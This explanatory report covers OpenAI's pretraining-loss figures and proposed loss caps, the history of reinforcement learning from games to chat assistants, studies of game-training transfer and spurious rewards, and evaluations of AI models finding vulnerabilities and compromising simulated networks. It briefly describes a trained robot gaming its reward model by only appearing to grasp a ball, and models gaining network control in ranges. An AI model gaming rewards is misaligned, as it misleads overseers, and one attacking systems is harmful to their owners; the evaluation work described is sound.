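Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, measured on internal company code that had been kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for an unnamed model behind recent results in mathematics. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This drop looks small next to the change in what the models can do.

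Most of the fall was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki also extrapolated to between 0.68 and 0.70 and, as Aubard reports, did not know what capabilities might appear there. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the earlier pace and five or six months at the later one.

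The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR estimates it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. If one model splits a text into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, its total loss is 100. If another splits the same text into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, its total is 96, so it predicts the text better despite the worse average. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that puts such totals on a common scale.

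Even if the break is real, pretraining may not keep improving this fast. A LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. A backlog like that can produce a steep fall only until it is used up.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were nearly equal, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that the loss figures leave out. Techkoll reports the opposite mismatch in early 2026, when there was a break in the loss but none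 in two indices that combine many capability tests. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra tokens of output to work through a problem.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each limit only when they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would be model-scoped and would have two advantages over a compute threshold. It would not loosen as data and training methods improve, and it would apply to recurrent networks and hybrids as well as Transformers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic.

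One weakness of a cap on loss is that developers could make a model's loss worse on purpose. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be as capable as any other. Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

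## Reinforcement learning and games

Researchers developed much of modern reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on board games, video games and simulated robots, where a computer can keep score and a program can fail millions of times with little harm. Some of the learning algorithms are now standard for training chat assistants, but the networks trained to play games have had almost no other use.

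### States, actions, rewards and policies

In the computer game Snake, the player steers a snake around a grid towards apples. The snake dies if it hits the edge or its own body. The positions of the snake and the apple at a given moment make up the state. The actions are up, down, left and right. Suppose the program gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple, −1 for dying and 0 for any other move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

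Most moves earn nothing at the time, so the program needs a way to credit them for apples it eats later. The usual method adds up the future rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and shrinks each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, an apple eaten on the next move is worth 1, and an apple eaten on the third move is worth 0.81.

Some methods learn what each action is worth. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Then

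Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the program has learned that the best move from the next square is worth 0.9, a move to that square is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Over many games, these values spread backwards from the apple one square at a time.

Other methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the program plays four games from the same position and scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the program makes the moves in the first game a little more likely, leaves those in the second unchanged, and makes those in the last two a little less likely. Researchers call the difference between a result and the average the "advantage". The update also reinforces any bad moves in the best game, but over many games these errors mostly cancel out.

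Both methods need only a way to try actions and a numerical score for how well those actions worked, so neither depends on any fact about snakes. Nobody had such a score for many useful tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, which is one reason researchers spent so long on games.

### One network design for 49 Atari games

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, used a convolutional network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Two years later they reported results on 49 games. The network took in the last four screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated Q for each joystick action. The team converted every reward to 1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. They also stored past play and trained the network on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are so similar that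 learning from them in order was unstable.

The team used the same architecture, algorithm and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. On 29 of the 49 games, the network reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach the first key.

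The same design could learn many games, but each trained model was still narrow, and one trained on Breakout could not play Pong. DeepMind was open about its larger aim, and its 2015 paper describes a single algorithm for a wide range of tasks as a central goal of general AI. A reader could have predicted that the method would spread to other tasks where performance can be scored.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

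DeepMind's next well-known system, AlphaGo, combined learning with tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves from the current position. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a program can't explore every sequence. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The search spent most of its time on moves that the first network rated highly and that had worked out well so far. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

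Over the next few years, DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from the system.

| Program | Human knowledge removed | Knowledge it still received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written formulas for judging positions | 30 million positions from human games, hand-designed board features, the rules | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and most designed features | The rules and the symmetry of the board | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
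| AlphaZero (2017) | Go's symmetry and other Go-specific choices | The rules of each game | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the results | Matched AlphaZero at all three games and set records on Atari |

AlphaGo Zero replaced the human games with self-play. Its network guided a search that usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then made the network imitate the search's choices and predict the winner, which improved the next search. After three days, it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee. MuZero also learned its own model of how each game responds to a move, so it could plan in Atari games without being given their rules.

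IBM's Deep Blue was built for chess. AlphaZero's algorithm worked on several games, but it needed a separate training run for each. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, is a difficult case for compute thresholds. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or about half of what GPT-3's training used. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have treated AlphaGo Zero the same as GPT-3, a general-purpose model.

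### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Policy optimisation, the direct adjustment of action probabilities, spread more widely than any other part of this research. Its main difficulty is that a policy collects its own training data. If one update is too large, the policy gets worse, its next games contain little worth learning from, and it may never recover. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening to a language model learning an easy version of Snake. At one high learning rate, the model's average return climbed to 0.613 and then fell to 0.015.

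In July 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published a simple remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action with probability 0.10 turns out well, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12. The program then has to collect new experience before it moves further.

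The team tested PPO on simulated robots and on 49 Atari games, the same number DeepMind had used. PPO did best of three methods on 30 games when performance was averaged over the whole of training. At the end of training, it led on only 19, while a rival method called ACER led on 28. PPO was easier to program and learned quickly, but these scores gave no sign that it would later help to produce ChatGPT.

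A month earlier, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had addressed the missing number. They asked people to watch two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and choose the better one. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

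e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. Reinforcement learning then used the reward model in place of a score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The other tests again used simulated robots and Atari games.

Both methods suit language models well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is already a policy because it gives a probability for every possible token. In 2019 OpenAI researchers replaced the video clips with passages written by GPT-2 and trained GPT-2 with PPO. People who followed the literature could see where the technique was going three years before it reached the public.

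In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the language model against it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November.

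For the largest InstructGPT model, the PPO stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. A stage that small would barely count toward a compute threshold, even though it helped turn a text predictor into something the public wanted to use. A 2017 rule on reinforcement learning would have covered ChatGPT, but also five years of research on simulated robots doing backflips and programs playing video games such as Breakout.

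### Rewards for checkable answers

A reward model can give a high score to a failed attempt. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or by running tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

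OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. DeepSeek also divides these figures by their standard deviation. This is the same calculation as in the Snake example, with PPO's clipping added. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers have to choose problems that the model solves only some of the time.

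DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by rewarding it only for giving correct answers and following a required format. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company later put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, on top of the millions it had spent on the base model. Developers now use the same approach for coding agents, which write and test programs.

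### Where tree search worked

Tree search spread too, but to fewer tasks. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to the method and the aim is to finish in the fewest moves. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero, found shorter sorting routines that are now part of a widely used C++ library. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to formal proofs and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

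In each of these cases, a program could determine exactly which moves were legal and whether the goal had been reached. Ordinary written reasoning lacks that structure. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and reported that it failed. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a language model chooses from around 100,000 tokens at each step. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The company also could not train a network to judge half-finished reasoning well enough. AlphaGo's equivalent network had learned from millions of positions in games with a clear winner.

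This was one company's attempt, and DeepSeek still thought search could help a finished model find better answers. But it fits the general pattern. Policy optimisation needs only a final score, while tree search also needs a manageable set of moves and a reliable way to judge positions along the way.

### Does playing games improve other reasoning?

In the examples so far, the algorithm spread to new uses. Since 2025, several groups have tested a stronger possibility, that a language model trained only on games gets better at other tasks, which would be capability spillover within a single model.

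In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of three short text games: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. The model got a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. Because one side can have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, the team kept a separate average result for each side of each game. Without this correction, the model soon stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves.

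The researchers then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and two broader multiple-choice ones. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
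| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The large gains all came from base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The two models that already had instruction training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The results do not divide neatly by manufacturer, because Octothinker is a Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics, but what a model learned before the games seems to matter a great deal. Imitation, which involves no reward, produced more than half of the improvement in both Qwen base models.

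Liu and colleagues argue that models learn habits of thought from games that carry over to other tasks. They had GPT-4.1 classify the models' reasoning, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions from late in training. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are compatible with transfer, but a model could also have had the habit already and come to use it more in both games and mathematics.

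Another of their results suggests a less interesting explanation. Pig Dice is a game of chance in which players decide when to stop rolling. Before training, the base model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won about 98%, and an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 97.6%. The base model had probably been failing to follow the instructions or make legal moves, since tic-tac-toe is unlikely to have taught it that much about probability.

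Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base with its official code and got a much smaller effect. By their figures, the average score over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, and about half of that gain came from a single mathematics test. They were proposing a rival method, so they had no incentive to get the best out of SPIRAL. Small tests also add noise. On the AIME, which has 30 questions, one more correct answer can move a score by 3.3 points. Their own method reached 43.3%, but it used GPT-4 to reward abstract and well-developed reasoning, so the training signal no longer came from the games alone.

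*GlyphBench* made the most direct comparison between training on games and other training. It trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems, using the same algorithm and learning rate. It then tested all the versions on 3,100 puzzles of 31 kinds, with three attempts at each.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
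| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

All three kinds of training helped, and with answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, games came first by 1.19 points. Mathematics training did better at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to tell which was better. The mathematics version also solved a slightly larger share of puzzles at least once in three attempts. Each version came from a single training run, so the ranking could change with another run. The comparison may also favour games, because a game can generate new positions indefinitely, while the mathematics version was trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems.

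Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no such gains outside the puzzles. Across seven sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 78.55% before game training and 78.42% after. On the two competitions held in 2026, whose problems are least likely to be in the model's training data, the scores were identical before and after. The success rate fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set of software repairs and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but both changes could be due to chance.

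Snake had a larger effect on a model that takes in images. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 36,000 Snake positions. The model earned a reward for correctly naming the best and worst next moves. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 49.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, from 44.8% to 55.0% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 82.6% on counting and arithmetic with pictures of simple objects.

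The gain in mathematics is small and may not come from Snake. The prompts included hints written by GPT-4o, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without the hints, the mathematics average rose only to 48.0%, although the picture score still reached 80.4%. So there is good evidence that Snake helped with spatial problems, but only weak evidence that it helped with mathematics in general.

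*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with simplified versions of Tetris and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Online shopping tasks | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
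| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

Performance improved on planning, did not change on mathematics and fell on database queries. The mathematics test is weak because a model that already gets nine in ten questions right has little room to improve. The fall on database queries is harder to dismiss. These experiments suggest that training on games helps most with tasks that resemble games, and that large gains on other tasks depend on the starting model.

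### Gains from random rewards

An experiment on mathematics makes even the larger gains difficult to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama models and OLMo, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

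A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often writes Python code to work through problems, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more.

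The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which the training algorithm inherited from PPO. Clipping lets a token with a probability of 0.1 rise only to 0.12, while a token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Random increases and decreases therefore do not quite cancel, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

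Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a study in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the model family that gained most in SPIRAL.

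Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found gains in OLMo on newly generated problems. They gave two versions of the model the same sample answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of main pretraining and the other from slightly later, when the model had begun to train on more selective data. In one set of 16 runs, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. The best run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%.

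The gap between 4.5 and 66.5 points shows that experiments with one training run per condition can be unreliable. It also suggests that the later version had an ability it rarely used, which some random sequences of updates happened to bring out.

Two results count against explaining the game experiments in the same way. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct Snake moves with random ones, their model averaged 49.4% across all benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% for the model trained with correct moves. Liu and colleagues found that playing against an opponent who moved at random made their model worse. But both teams ran these controls on Qwen models, and a random opponent differs from a random reward because good play still wins more often.

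Answer format is another possible source of false gains. Benchmarks usually use a program that looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as inside a box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests from other subjects. On one test, a standard program measured a gain of 30.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, while a program that also accepted answers in ordinary text measured 9.8. Changes in format accounted for 82% of the reported gain across four pairs of models of about this size, but almost none of it for one larger pair.

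SPIRAL is vulnerable to this problem because its models learned to box their moves, and Feng and colleagues' prompts asked for boxed answers in both the games and the mathematics. However, Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 10.5 points on the six mathematics tests, the same as its overall gain, so the two multiple-choice tests did not inflate the average. Lyu found that most models already boxed their mathematics answers before training, which left little room for a false gain.

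Whether training teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had matters more to scientists than to regulators. If training on Snake makes a model better at geometry, the model has the improved skill either way, and a safety test run before that training would have missed it.

### An experiment that would settle it

Each existing study has part of a good design. A decisive experiment would put the same models through several conditions with equal amounts of training.

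| Condition | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|
| No training, but worked examples in the prompt | The model only needed a better prompt |
| Games, with rewards for answer format only | It learned where to put its answer |
| Games, with random results | Training amplified habits it already had |
| Games, with real results | Playing well taught it something, if it beats the three conditions above |
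| Mathematics, with correct rewards | How much direct training can achieve |

The first condition follows a suggestion by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt without training. SPIRAL gave its untrained Qwen models worked examples on only two of the eight benchmarks.

The models should come from several families, including Llama and OLMo as well as Qwen. OLMo is particularly useful because its training data are public, so researchers can check whether a test problem was in them. The test problems should be new, either generated for the experiment or taken from competitions held after the models were trained. The same program should extract every model's answers, wherever they appear in the output, and the length limit should be high enough that few answers get cut off.

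If games teach general reasoning, training on real game results should improve performance on new problems more than training on random results or format rewards, in every model family. If games mainly bring out abilities learned in pretraining, random results and format rewards should produce most of the same gain in some families, and none of the three should help much in others.

Such an experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to train their model, which has 4 billion weights. Testing four training conditions on five models, with five runs of each, would take 100 runs, or about 3,000 GPU-hours at that rate. Five runs may be too few for the random condition, because Mao and colleagues used 16 or 32 runs for it and their results still ranged from no change to a sixfold improvement.

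## Code generation and cyberattack ability

Programming suits both next-word prediction, because programs are text, and reinforcement learning, because running a program can show whether it works. It has become a major commercial use of language models. Models that write programs well have also become good at breaking into computers, and developers and governments now treat this ability as a distinct security risk.

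### Codex

OpenAI found in early tests that GPT-3 could write very simple Python programs, although nobody had trained it to. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at the company built Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

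OpenAI tested Codex on 164 short problems, each with a written description and a set of automatic checks. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. When Codex wrote 100 programs for each problem, at least one passed the checks on 70.2% of the problems. Someone who can run the programs and discard the failures can therefore solve many more problems with the same model. Today's coding agents do this themselves and use the error message from each failed run to correct the program.

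Chen and colleagues also assessed security and judged that Codex did not make malicious software much easier to write. It was no better than existing scanning tools at spotting vulnerabilities, which are faults that let an outsider misuse a program. But they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding complicated vulnerabilities. They published this forecast, which gave no date, almost five years before it came true.

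### Why repairing programs teaches a model to find faults

Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 20 characters and never checks the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and the program crashes. To fix this, a coding agent has to find what kind of input causes the crash, confirm it by running the program, trace the crash to the missing check and add the check. An attacker has to do the same things, apart from adding the check.

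The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that turns the crash into something useful, such as control of the machine. Writing one is harder than finding the fault, but the method is still to write code, run it and correct it when it fails.

Faults of this kind are also unusually easy to verify. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a standard tool that separates real memory errors from false reports. Their team at Anthropic had sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. A developer could use the same kind of check as a reward, which would make it easy to train a model directly to find such faults.

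### How Mythos Preview acquired the ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues had spent about a month testing the model on real software. They put each program and its source code on an isolated machine and essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those most likely to contain serious faults, and another copy checked their reports.

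Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The larger change was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox faults into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the experiment was repeated. In tests on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview got complete control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 got complete control of none. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so outsiders had almost no warning from published results.

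Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, this is capability spillover within a single trained model.

But laboratories do work on security tasks directly. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that a small research team had tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team said it had avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. OpenAI has also released security versions of its models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. That release is weaker evidence of direct training,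 because a model that refuses fewer requests may not be more skilled.

Anthropic's account is therefore plausible for exploits but less convincing for finding faults, because it had deliberately improved that ability in an earlier model. The spillover may have been between fairly similar skills, from defensive security work to attack. It would still be difficult to prevent. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a developer who wanted to leave out the ability to exploit them would probably have to give up much of the ability to patch them.

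Outsiders could not check most of these results in April, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic had human experts review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This argument is more about how much damage such models do than about whether they have the ability, for which there is independent evidence.

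### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

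Each of those challenges tests one skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, represents a small company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished.

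The network was an easy target because no defenders were trying to stop the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell from the test how the model would do against better-defended networks. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have improved its results.

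Mythos Preview initially failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on each machine (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find.

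AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the results of a test in which the models started with a connection to a research network but no passwords. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the network and gave them no other guidance.

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
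| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

Both Astra models did original security research during their runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months of human work on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those five months building the range, not trying to solve it.

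The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors looks much smaller on individual tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives Sol an average success rate of 94% on single network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Long attacks magnify such differences. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time will finish 4% of its attempts, compared with 29% at 94% per step and 82% at 99%. This calculation is simplified, because in a real attack a model can retry a failed step or look for another route, but the same arithmetic made GPT-3's progress at addition look sudden.

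### How hard was the target?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. It also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They effectively started where an attacker would be after breaking in. AISI plans to test the break-in and what follows it separately in the next version.

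Zorz lists other weaknesses in the test. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. A real network would give an attacker more to navigate but also more ways in, so the test could have been easier or harder than a real attack.

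The most important omission is probably defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder. A real security team might have noticed something during the 15 hours of a typical run. Irregular's results suggest that this could matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra was much better at getting in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored about the same on avoiding detection (52% versus 51%).

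Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result does not necessarily contradict this, because AISI's setup error and missing protections made Zero Energy less secure than its designers intended. Neither test covered everything the models might do. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it.

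### Rules on uses and attackers

Few lists of high-risk AI uses include coding assistants, because these lists tend to cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Adding programming to the lists would cover millions of harmless users without identifying the dangerous ones.

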